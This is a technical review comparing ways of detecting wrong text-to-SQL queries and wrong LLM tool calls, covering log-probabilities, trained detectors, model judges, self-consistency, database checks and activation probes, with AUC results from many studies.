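The largest gain over probability, from 0.670 to 0.817 for SmBoP, is the least informative. SmBoP builds queries by joining fragments and doesn't assign a probability to the finished query, so the researchers approximated one by rescaling the scores of its best candidates. The dropout score, which measures how much SmBoP's score for a query varies over ten noisy runs, reached 0.792 without any labels. It also beat the detectors trained on the errors of RESDSQL or NatSQL. The detector trained on SmBoP's own errors gained only 0.025 over the dropout score.

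The other two comparisons are more convincing because RESDSQL and NatSQL write from left to right, so their log-probabilities are genuine. Summing these over the whole query ranks queries in the same order as multiplying the token probabilities, which was the best formula on Spider in later tests. The detector still raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.807 for RESDSQL and from 0.792 to 0.869 for NatSQL. With about 1,000 test queries, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.015.

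The graph networks added at most 0.009 to the AUC when training and test errors came from the same system, a gain that could be due to chance. How the researchers collected the errors mattered more. When they trained the detector on NatSQL's errors on questions that NatSQL had already seen in training, its AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.838 on new NatSQL queries and from 0.782 to 0.713 on SmBoP's queries, apparently because a model's mistakes on familiar questions differ from its mistakes on new ones.

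The trained detector's higher AUC meant that both models could answer more questions at a required accuracy. If 95% of the answers must be correct, RESDSQL could answer 365 questions using its probability, 409 using dropout and 462 using the trained detector. SmBoP could answer 8, 295 and 520, respectively. The paper's text gives the improvement as 76% to 175%, but for RESDSQL the gain calculated from these counts is only 13% over dropout and 27% over probability.

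The same detectors were much less useful for choosing among several candidate queries for one question. When Chen and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest detector score, SmBoP's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.2% and RESDSQL's from 77.9% to 75.7%. Only NatSQL, the weakest of the three, improved, from 71.3% to 72.5%. A detector with an AUC above 0.8 across questions can evidently still fail to separate similar queries for the same question.

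The detector also receives no schema. Adding table and column names made it worse in early experiments. The researchers suggest that it does well without them because Spider's questions tend to mention the columns the query needs. The shop owner's question about how much customers have paid mentions neither gross nor net. A detector given only this question and `SUM(gross)` has no information that a `net` column exists, so it should do worse on such questions.

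### Adding the schema and artificial errors

*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces HEROSQL, a detector that takes the schema as input. It represents a query at two levels. The upper level is the logical plan, the sequence of operations that produce the result, such as scanning a table, filtering rows and adding up a column. The lower level is a syntax tree for the details of each operation. A small embedding model turns every element into a list of numbers, and a graph network combines these lists, first within each operation and then across the plan. Another small network compares the combined representation with the question.

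Some of the training errors are artificial. Starting from a correct query, a program makes one of four kinds of change:

- It reverses an operator, for example `>` to `<=` or AND to OR.
- It replaces a column or table with another from the same schema.
- It changes a constant, such as an age of 30 to 40.
- It swaps one aggregate function for another, such as AVG for MAX.

The program keeps the altered query only if it returns a different result from the original query. Changing net to gross in `SELECT SUM(net) FROM orders` would reproduce the mistake in the shop example.

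The researchers trained versions of the detector with a Qwen embedding model (0.6 billion parameters) and a Gemma embedding model (0.3 billion). The table shows the AUC of the full detector, a version that takes the query as plain text, and a baseline called ConfScore in the paper.

| Test set | Qwen, full | Qwen, plain text | Qwen, ConfScore | Gemma, full | Gemma, plain text | Gemma, ConfScore |
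|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.615 | 0.592 | 0.514 | 0.635 | 0.614 | 0.505 |
| Spider | 0.673 | 0.612 | 0.507 | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.502 |
| EHRSQL | 0.695 | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.621 | 0.461 |
| Spider 2.0 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.448 | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.523 |

The full detector beat ConfScore by 0.075 to 0.198. ConfScore is a small Qwen or Gemma model's confidence in an explanation it writes after receiving the question and the query. It doesn't use the probabilities of the model that wrote the query, so the margin doesn't show that the detector beats that model's own confidence. The paper credits ConfScore to Somov and Tutubalina, whose original filter reached 0.93 for T5 on EHRSQL, the hospital questions. ConfScore was at or below chance there. The two tests used different queries, and the original one included unanswerable questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the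 two scores as the same method.

Qiu and colleagues therefore don't show whether their detector beats ordinary log-probabilities. Its AUCs of 0.615 and 0.635 on BIRD are lower than the 0.669 Richardson got from the average logprob, but the queries were again different.

The comparison with the plain-text version is fairer because both versions had the same labels. Representing the query's structure raised the AUC by between 0.014 and 0.063. Removing the artificial errors from the training data lowered it by between 0.007 and 0.074, so how the errors were collected again mattered at least as much as the network's design.

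In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues' detector had an AUC on Spider of only 0.466 in the Qwen results and 0.628 in the Gemma results, far below the 0.807 to 0.869 in the original paper. The queries came from a newer language model, whose mistakes may be harder to spot than those of the older systems. The reimplementation may also have been weaker than the original. The high AUCs from 2023 may not hold for current models.

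Even with a modest AUC, HEROSQL helped another model correct its queries. GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD's development questions rose from 51.4% to 53.2% when HEROSQL selected the queries to retry and marked their suspicious parts. When a language model was asked to find the errors instead, accuracy fell to 49.1%.

### Checks that use the database

Some mistakes can be found only by checking the data. For example, a filter for clients with gender = 'Female' looks plausible, but it matches no rows if the column contains only F and M. The system in *SQLens* runs nine checks of this kind for warning signs such as conditions that match no rows, joins on unrelated columns and unnecessary tables. It also uses a language model for five more checks, including ones for ambiguous columns and for conflicts between the query and BIRD's evidence.

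Each check misses more than half of the errors, and some raise more false alarms than others. On queries from MAC-SQL, one of the text-to-SQL systems in the study, the check for abnormal results was right every time it flagged a query, but it found only 7% of the wrong queries. The check for unnecessary tables was right for only 62% of the queries it flagged, because extra tables may slow a query down without changing its result.

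Weak supervision combines the checks without labels. Each check either marks a query as wrong or gives no opinion. Three additional rules mark a query as correct, one when no check flags it, one when no database check does, and one when no language-model check does. A statistical model then estimates how accurate each check is from how they agree and disagree. For example, if two checks that work in different ways often flag the same queries, both are probably picking up real errors. The model's estimates of which queries are correct serve as provisional labels for training an ordinary classifier.

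The researchers compared this detector with a version trained on true labels and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The same model had generated all the queries, as part of four systems.

| System | Share of queries correct | Claude's stated confidence | Checks without labels | Checks with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 59% | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.651 |
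| DIN-SQL | 39% | 0.730 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| MAC-SQL | 60% | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| CHESS | 68% | 0.642 | 0.633 | 0.630 |

The checks gave a clear improvement only for DIN-SQL, the least accurate system. For the other three systems, all differences were within the variation between test samples. About 47% of DIN-SQL's wrong queries had a condition that matched no rows, compared with 8% for MAC-SQL and 11% for CHESS. Such a mistake often produces an empty result, which can be noticed without a detector.

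At its chosen threshold, the detector found 49% of the errors from the simple prompt, while Claude found 10% when asked whether each query was correct. Claude's figure was low because it rarely called its own queries wrong, and a better threshold on its stated confidence would have caught more. The checks also explain what is wrong, and using those explanations to repair queries raised the accuracy of CHESS from 67.9% to 69.7%.

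The study includes no comparison with token probabilities, which Anthropic doesn't provide. When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, the realistic alternatives are its stated confidence or the agreement between its samples.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The reported gains are hard to compare because the detectors had different inputs and different opponents:

| Detector | Baseline | Inputs the baseline lacks | Gain in AUC |
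|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The model's own probability | Clause counts from 20 queries | 0.035 to 0.059 |
| Chen and colleagues, RESDSQL and NatSQL | The system's own probability | Text of the question and the query | 0.045 and 0.077 |
| Chen and colleagues, SmBoP | An approximate probability | Text of the question and the query | 0.147 |
| *SQLens*, with labels | Claude's stated confidence | Database and language-model checks | −0.013 to 0.105 |
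| Qiu and colleagues | A small model's confidence in its explanation | Labelled training queries and the query's structure | 0.075 to 0.198 |

The detectors' gains over a model's actual probability were between 0.035 and 0.077. All the gains above 0.08 came from comparisons with some other score. The first two rows are therefore the best evidence of what a detector adds to logprobs.

Labels improve a trained detector's AUC less than one might expect. Fitting a single score, such as a raw probability, to labels doesn't change how it ranks queries, so its AUC stays the same. Labels do help when a detector has to weigh several inputs. *SQLens* compares two versions of a detector that use the same checks, one with true labels and one without. Labels changed the AUC by between −0.004 and 0.032, with an average gain of 0.014. However, people had already built their knowledge of SQL errors into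 those checks. A neural network such as Chen and colleagues' starts without that knowledge and can't work without labels.

Comparing the calibration of a trained detector with that of a raw probability would be unfair, because only the detector has learned from labels. In Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 70B on BIRD, the raw probability had a calibration error of 0.234. Platt scaling, which adds only the labels, reduced the error to 0.055, and adding the clause counts reduced it further to 0.031. The labels therefore account for most of the improvement in calibration but none of the improvement in AUC.

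Several detectors also take the probability as an input, including those of Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. With enough training data, such a detector should rarely do worse than the probability alone, because it can learn to ignore its other inputs. The useful measure is how much those other inputs add. Liu and colleagues isolate this best, because their two methods use the same queries, labels and probability and differ only in the clause counts.

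Even so, the clause counts require generating 20 queries per question, while the probability requires only one. Agreement among samples needs no training, and it beat log-probability for most of the models that Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues did not test a regression that combines the probability with the share of samples matching the whole query. Such a test would show whether counting individual clauses helps, or whether most of the gain comes from generating more queries.

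It is even less clear what inputs that are easier to obtain add. Chen and colleagues never combined their detector with the probability, and neither did Hasson and Guo in their test on parts of queries, but Richardson's 2026 study of unseen databases gave one detector the log-probability. A team with log-probabilities and labelled queries can run the comparison on its own data by fitting one logistic regression to the log-probability alone and another to the log-probability plus the features under consideration, then comparing their AUCs on the same held-out queries. If the difference is only 0.01 or so, a thousand held-out queries may be too few to distinguish it from chance.

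## Detectors on unseen databases, compared with a model judge

A company that adds a new database has no labelled queries for it, so any trained detector has to work on a schema it wasn't trained on. In July 2026, Richardson measured how much worse detectors perform on unseen databases and compared them with model judges, which need no labels. GPT-4o-mini answered 800 BIRD questions over eight databases, and 45.1% of the scored queries were correct.

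The scores that need neither training nor a second model had these AUCs:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| String self-consistency (size of the largest group of identical samples) | 0.675 |
| Average log-probability | 0.669 |
| Structural self-consistency (samples with the same structure) | 0.619 |
| Execution self-consistency (samples with the same result) | 0.613 |
| Schema relevance (similarity of the question to the tables and columns used) | 0.553 |
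| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |

The gap of 0.006 between log-probability and string self-consistency is not significant. Its 95% interval runs from 0.028 in favour of self-consistency to 0.017 in favour of log-probability.

The paper's abstract gives a range of about 0.61 to 0.68 for all the scores in this table except log-probability. None of those scores exceeds 0.68, but two of them, schema relevance and whether the query runs, are well below the range, so the scores vary more than the abstract implies.

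### Holding out one database at a time

Richardson trained each detector on seven databases and tested it on the eighth to simulate a new database. Each database was left out in turn, and the table shows the average of the eight AUCs. The "familiar" column comes from an ordinary test, where the training and test data come from the same databases.

| Detector | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
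|---|---|---|
| Classifier using embeddings, log-probability and self-consistency | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text encoder | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o judge, no training | – | 0.710 |

All four trained detectors scored between 0.107 and 0.136 lower on unseen databases than on familiar ones. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.032 on familiar databases but by only 0.003 on unseen ones. Richardson concludes that the detectors learned patterns specific to particular schemas, which would also fit the losses Hasson and Guo saw when they scored single parts of queries.

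The judge scored higher than both fine-tuned detectors on all eight databases. If the judge and a detector were equally good, this would happen only once in 256 times for that detector. The judge's average lead of 0.040 over ModernBERT is less conclusive on its own. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages, but with about 100 queries per database, each has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

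The figures for familiar databases may be too high. Richardson does not say whether all eight queries for a question stayed on the same side of the split. If they didn't, a detector could have done well by recognising questions from its training data.

### Averaged and pooled AUCs

On the same 800 queries, the GPT-4o judge has an AUC of 0.710 when averaged over the eight databases and 0.770 when all queries are pooled. Because the databases are similar in size, only about one correct–wrong pair in eight comes from the same database. By Bulut's formula for pooled AUCs, the judge's AUC on the other pairs must be about 0.78. It is higher on these pairs partly because the judge gave lower scores to queries from databases on which GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes.

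On unseen databases, the judge leads the trained detectors by 0.040 to 0.051 when its score of 0.710 is used, which is the proper comparison. Comparing the detectors' 0.66 with the judge's 0.770 mixes two kinds of figure and overstates the lead as about 0.11.

The detectors' losses on new databases may also be smaller than they look. Richardson does not state whether the AUCs for familiar databases are pooled. If they are, the fall from 0.768 to 0.661 combines the effects of new databases and averaging. Averaging alone lowers the untrained judge's AUC by 0.060, about half of what the trained detectors lost.

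The comparison with log-probability has the same problem. The feature classifier's AUC of 0.661 on unseen databases is an average, while the 0.669 for log-probability alone, which is one of the classifier's inputs, is pooled. The paper reports no averaged figure for log-probability. If averaging lowered its AUC as much as it lowered the judge's, it would be about 0.61, below the classifier's. The study therefore leaves open whether a trained detector beats log-probability alone on a new database.

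For program code, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found a similar difference between the two kinds of comparison. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, they trained predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another. The predictors kept much of their AUC, largely because they identified problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several programs for the same problem.

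### Attempts to close the gap

Richardson tried several ways to make a fine-tuned detector work better on new databases:

| Training | AUC on unseen databases |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BIRD databases only | 0.659 |
| Spider's 20 databases added | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instead of 1.5B | 0.662 |
| A strong judge's verdicts as labels | 0.653 |
| The judge's verdicts and written reasoning | 0.564 |
| Trained on Spider, tested on BIRD | 0.672 |
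| Trained on BIRD, tested on Spider | 0.713 |

The paper concludes that none of these closed the gap to the GPT-4o judge. That is true on BIRD, although adding Spider's databases narrowed the gap to 0.028. The last row should instead be compared with GPT-4o's AUC on Spider, which was 0.712. A small detector trained only on BIRD seems to have matched that AUC, provided both figures were calculated in the same way.

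Training on more databases does not guarantee a better result. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 2,000 queries from 69 BIRD databases and tested it on 1,521 queries from 11 others. Most of its 67 features are assessments by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, such as whether the question is ambiguous or a join is justified. The detector's AUC on the pooled test queries was 0.645, compared with 0.583 for GradeSQL-7B, a fine-tuned language model. Averaged over the 11 databases, the AUCs were lower, at 0.63 and 0.54.

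Results also varied widely between databases, so the average doesn't reliably predict how a detector will do on a company's one new database. TraceSQL's AUC ranged from 0.56 on California schools to 0.69 on European football, and GradeSQL's ranged from 0.37 on superheroes to 0.63 on Formula 1.

A detector with a low AUC across questions can still help to choose among queries for one question. In *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026) built GradeSQL to do this. OmniSQL-7B wrote 32 queries for each question on BIRD's development databases, which were absent from GradeSQL's training data. Accuracy was 63.9% with one query per question, 67.0% when choosing the most common result, and 68.9% when choosing the query with the highest GradeSQL score. At least one of the 32 queries was right for 80.6% of questions, the most that any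 selection method could reach. A 14-billion-parameter version of the detector added 0.3 points, while a 32-billion-parameter version did worse than the original.

The most encouraging result for trained detectors comes from Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*. Their system runs a small model on the user's own hardware and passes doubtful questions to an agent that uses Claude Opus 5.5:

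1. The small model proposes up to 32 queries, and the system runs them.
2. A trained validator scores each query.
3. The system groups the queries by result and measures the gap in score between the two best groups.
4. If the gap is at least 3.0, the small model's answer stands. Otherwise the question goes to the agent.

One test used 227 questions on eight databases published between July and October 2026. The small model alone answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. The system kept 102 of its answers, 96.1% of them correct, and passed on the other 125 questions. These percentages imply that it passed on 78 of the small model's 82 errors and 47 of its 145 correct answers. This decision has an AUC of 0.81 when treated as a two-valued score.

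That is far better than the detectors above did on new databases, but the questions were easier than BIRD's. The gap also compares several candidates, so it may be more informative than a score for one query. The whole system answered 94.3% of the questions correctly and cost 20% less than the agent alone, which answered 97.4% correctly. On BIRD's development questions, the same threshold lowered accuracy by 2.9 points compared with sending every question to the agent.

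### Untrained judges

Richardson also tested three judges that had no training for the task. Each saw the schema, the question, BIRD's evidence and the query. The AUCs in this table are pooled:

| Judge | AUC | Lead over string self-consistency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 | 0.004 to 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 0.053 to 0.138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 | 0.060 to 0.141 |
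| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 | – |

The combined score comes from a logistic regression fitted on some of the questions and tested on the rest. It beat GPT-4o alone by 0.052, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.073. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.43, so they often differed on which queries were risky. Adding string self-consistency to GPT-4o's score did not help (AUC 0.754).

The regression also improved calibration. The calibration error was 0.319 for GPT-4o's raw probabilities and 0.210 for Claude's, but 0.031 for the combined score. The fitting and test questions presumably covered the same databases, so calibration might be worse on a new database. The ranking should degrade less, because a regression with two inputs can learn little that is specific to one schema.

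Judges performed worse on queries from a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries by GPT-4.1-mini, its AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.641 for string self-consistency. Asking a model to correct its own work did not remove the need for a judge. After one round of review, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but its stated confidence was at least 0.9 for 99% of the revised queries and had an AUC of 0.637.

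It is less clear why the judges work on databases where the trained detectors fail. A judge given only the question and the query had an AUC of 0.692. The AUC was 0.688 with the schema added and 0.724 with both the schema and the evidence. Richardson takes this as a sign that the judge reasons about the query rather than looking up schema details.

Memorization could produce the same pattern. BIRD has been public since 2023, and a judge that has memorized a reference query can spot a wrong answer without the schema. Memon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a question and the name of its database. Across four sets of public benchmark questions, it reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries word for word. Richardson's judges are older than Opus 5.5, so they may have memorized less. Still, the databases were new only to the trained detectors, so the judges may have had an unfair advantage.

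### How many questions a system can answer

Suppose an operator accepts errors in at most 20% of the answers it gives. Richardson reports these shares of questions answered:

| Score | Questions answered at a 20% error target |
|---|---|
| Feature classifier, familiar databases | 21% |
| GPT-4o judge | 9% |
| String self-consistency | 1% |

Since 45.1% of the queries were right, even a system with a perfect ranking could answer only 56% of the questions at this target. The feature classifier answered more than twice as many as the judge, although their AUCs on familiar databases were almost equal (0.768 and 0.770). This can happen because a strict target depends only on the highest-scoring queries, while AUC depends on the whole ranking. The paper reports this comparison only for databases with labelled queries, not for unseen ones.

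In a separate test, Richardson chose thresholds for a combined score on half of the questions and applied them to the other half:

| Error target | Questions answered | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

Self-consistency had no usable threshold at any of these targets. The first row covers only about 36 questions, five of them answered wrongly, so the true error rate could easily be above 20%. Richardson also calculated thresholds with a statistical guarantee, but this was possible only at the 40% target, where the system answered 16% of the questions.

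Any guarantee of this kind depends on the labels. Liu, Qiao and colleagues set thresholds so that wrong answers should make up at most 10% of all questions, with unanswered questions not counted as wrong. When SQL experts judged the answers, 20.0% of all questions had wrong answers for one model and 17.2% for another.

### Are the errors in the computation?

According to Richardson, the judges succeed because GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are usually in the calculation rather than the choice of tables and columns, and a judge can detect calculation errors that a schema-relevance score can't.

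The number of joins in the reference query made little difference to accuracy, which was 48% with none and 45% with three or more. Accuracy was only 28% when the reference query used arithmetic such as a ratio, 28% when it contained a nested query and 29% when it grouped rows. On the arithmetic questions, the GPT-4o judge had an AUC of 0.813, compared with 0.716 for string self-consistency.

These figures show which questions are hard but don't identify the errors in the answers. For example, a model can fail a question about a ratio by dividing the wrong columns. The number of joins is also a poor measure of whether the model chose the right column. In the shop example, using `SUM(gross)` instead of `SUM(net)` involves no join.

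Richardson classes 225 questions as heavy on logic because their reference queries use arithmetic, nesting, CASE expressions or grouping. The accuracy figures imply about 159 errors on these questions and 280 on the other 575, so nearly two thirds of the errors came from questions with none of those features. The judge's lead over self-consistency was also larger on those questions, at 0.117 compared with 0.073 on the logic-heavy ones. Richardson attributes this difference to all the samples often agreeing on the same wrong answer to a simple question.

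The judge's advantage therefore extends well beyond computation. Someone would have to sort the wrong queries by type of mistake to find out how many use the wrong columns.

### Newer models as judges

Later work with newer models makes the judges' advantage look less certain. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (October 2026) had GPT-5.1 answer each question in BIRD and Spider five times. They also used GPT-5.1 as the judge and compared its scores with the share of samples that agreed with the chosen answer.

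| Test | Agreement | Judge | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.771 |
| BIRD, second run | 0.739 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| Spider | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.837 |

Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled the answers by comparing each with the reference, allowing differences in form. When Venkat and Anjali used execution correctness instead, they got the opposite of Richardson's result. The judge did worse than agreement in all three tests, scoring 0.605 against 0.639 on a comparable set of Spider answers.

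Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. GPT-5.1 judged its own answers, so it may have repeated its misreadings. Many answers also failed execution correctness because of their form, such as giving a name instead of an ID, and a judge asked whether an answer is right has no basis for predicting those failures.

Adding a model from a second provider also helped on Spider. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each question once and used its agreement with GPT-5.1 to break ties, which raised the AUC from 0.749 to 0.800. Under execution correctness, the gain was smaller, at 0.025. Fitting weights did not help on new databases. In the first BIRD run, a logistic regression tested only on databases left out of the fitting had an AUC of 0.718, about the same as agreement alone.

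Model judges vary widely in how well they agree with human labels. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) measured this agreement on 200 random questions about one telecom database, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.42, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, scored 0.94 at about 1/300 of Opus's cost per call. On a harder set, requiring both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini to flag an error lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57. Richardson's gain from combining two judges may therefore depend on both being good.

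The same researchers found probable faults in 27 of 106 reference queries for BIRD's financial database, and an independent annotator confirmed 23 of them. Such faults carry over into the labels, so the published AUCs for judges on BIRD may be too low.

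## Tool calls and extracted data records

A wrong SQL query usually gives someone a wrong figure to read, but a wrong tool call can send money or delete a file straight away. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund order 3, which had a list price of 80 and cost the customer 60. The model writes:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 3, "amount": 80}}
```

The call is valid JSON, the function exists and both arguments are numbers, so the shop's software pays out 20 too much. The format fixes most of the tokens, and only a few carry a decision:

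| Part of the call | What the model decides | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the call | Whether to call a tool at all | The customer only asked how refunds work |
| `issue_refund` | Which tool to use | The customer wanted `issue_credit` |
| `3` | Which order | The customer meant order 2 |
| `80` | How much to pay | The customer paid 60 |
| Braces, quotation marks, `name`, `arguments`, `order_id`, `amount` | Nothing | – |

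If the model should have called a tool but replied in words, there is no call to score.

Yeats and colleagues sorted the errors that 18 open models made on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public set of requests with reference calls. For two of the models, these were the shares of all requests:

| Error | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Unnecessary call | 0.9% | 0.7% |
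| Wrong data type | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Invented tool or argument name | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Missing argument | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Unreadable syntax | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Checking the call against the schema can catch the last four types of error, but not wrong values or unnecessary calls, which make up more than half of each model's errors.

### Token probabilities of a call

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested probability scores on BFCL's Python tasks with eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They left out calls that a parser would reject. The table gives the average AUC over the eight models:

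| Requests | Product | Average log-probability | Lowest token probability | Entropy of ten samples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function offered, one call needed | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Several functions offered, one call needed | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| One function offered, several calls needed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| All answerable requests | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
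| The same, plus requests that no function fits | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The product did about as well here as it did for SQL in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's tests. Its lead over the average was 0.05 when length alone had an AUC of 0.61, and 0.01 when length predicted correctness no better than chance. Spiess and colleagues' results for code follow the same pattern, which suggests that part of the product's lead again comes from length.

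Drawing ten samples brought no clear benefit. Restricting the scores to the tokens that carry meaning barely changed the AUC, but it improved the calibration of the product of token probabilities. Tokens with probabilities near 1 barely affect a product, so removing them can't change the ranking much.

### Probes for tool-calling errors

Yeats and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the last token of each call, with one probe at every fifth layer. They used 750 BFCL requests per model, of which 600 involved Python functions, 100 Java and 50 JavaScript. They trained each probe on 70% of the calls and tested it on the rest, counting a call as wrong if it had any type of error. They excluded the four least accurate models, which left 14.

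For most models, the probes had an AUC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and late layers. Their AUC averaged about 0.06 higher for the four models with 70 billion parameters than for the nine with about 8 billion. The baseline was perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as average log-probability. Its mean AUC was 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones, so the probes' lead was about 0.12 smaller for the larger models. Each test set had only 225 calls, and a 70-billion-parameter model got about 25 of them wrong, so an AUC near 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 for these models.

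The mix of programming languages could explain much of the probes' success. The published accuracies for Qwen3-8B imply these counts over all 750 requests:

| Requests | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 575 | 25 |
| Java and JavaScript | 91 | 59 |

A score based only on the language, with every Java or JavaScript call rated as risky, would have an AUC of 0.78 for this model and between 0.68 and 0.79 across all 14 models. Activations at the end of a call very probably encode its language, whereas a model can be just as confident in Java as in Python. This may also be why perplexity did so poorly for the smaller models. On Python requests alone, Ye and colleagues got AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 from average log-probability with models of similar size.

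Yeats and colleagues also tested a second dataset, 35,781 Python calls from a collection of tool-use conversations called Glaive. Probes for five models with about 8 billion parameters each reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98, and did only slightly worse when wrong values were the only errors. Differences between programming languages can't explain these results, since every call is in Python. However, the paper doesn't describe keeping all calls to the same function in either the training set or the test set, so the probes may have learned which functions the models tend to call incorrectly.

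The researchers ran two tests of whether the probes work beyond their training data. In the first, they trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, and tested them on others, such as unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. The AUC was still above 0.75 for many models. The second test is closer to the case of a company that adds new tools. The researchers trained probes to detect wrong values on Glaive and tested them on BFCL, then did the reverse. The AUC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75, about 0.2 below the results within Glaive.

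Catching 90% of wrong calls with the probes on the 70-billion-parameter models meant also flagging about 34% of correct ones. These models made errors on about 11% of requests, so out of 1,000 calls, a probe would flag about 100 wrong calls and 300 correct ones.

Yeats and colleagues report that probes worked better on models with general training than on models trained specifically for tool use. In their most direct comparison, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes 3, a related model trained for tool use. But wrong data types made up 79% of Llama's errors on BFCL, compared with 31% of Hermes's, and these errors may be easier to detect.

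### Four scores on the same calls

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (November 2026), Bhandari and Lingthep compared a probe with three simpler scores on 3,836 steps by three agents. The agents worked through multi-step tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel and chat tools. Bhandari and Lingthep trained the probes only on ordinary runs and tested them on other tasks, both in ordinary runs and under three hostile conditions in which misleading instructions reached the agent.

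The probe held up in two of the three hostile conditions, with AUCs within about 0.04 of its result in ordinary runs. The third was the hardest for the probe with every model:

| Model and condition | Probe | Mean token entropy | Mean log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, ordinary | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, hardest | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
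| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hardest | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |

For Qwen2.5-14B in the hardest condition, the probe's AUC was 0.327 below that of entropy, 0.313 below log-probability and 0.299 below self-consistency. Each difference had a p-value of 0.0036 after correction for multiple comparisons, and no other difference in AUC was significant in this test. The paper plots confidence intervals for 72 differences, half in AUC and half in average precision, but doesn't print the numbers. Of these intervals, 22 exclude zero.

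Log-probability scored between 0.72 and 0.82 in all twelve combinations of model and condition. It also beat the probe in every one, including the ordinary runs that matched the probe's training, which seems to contradict Yeats and colleagues. But this probe used the activations from just before the model began the call, so it had no information about the arguments the model then wrote. It also used only the last layer and was trained on about 340 steps per model, which the researchers divided further by position in the task. The study is therefore good evidence that log-probabilities are robust, but weaker evidence against probes in general.

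The comparison leaves out 311 steps where the agent should have called a tool but didn't. Log-probabilities can't flag these steps, but a probe that runs before any call could in principle catch them.

### A probe compared with repeated calls

In the earlier *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small neural network, on last-layer activations from the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. They used 2,411 calls per model from Glaive and counted a call as wrong if its function or arguments differed from the reference. They compared the probe with two scores that measure agreement across three runs of the model. These two scores gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only one of them. Precision and recall are for detecting wrong calls.

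| Model | Probe: precision, recall | Probe: accuracy | Agreement: precision, recall | Agreement: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.86 | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.00, 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.34, 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.99, 0.45 | 0.94 |

The probe's reported recall is higher on all three models, but it is averaged over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the probe had higher recall only for Qwen. Its accuracy for Qwen was 74%, lower than the 83% that flagging no calls would have given.

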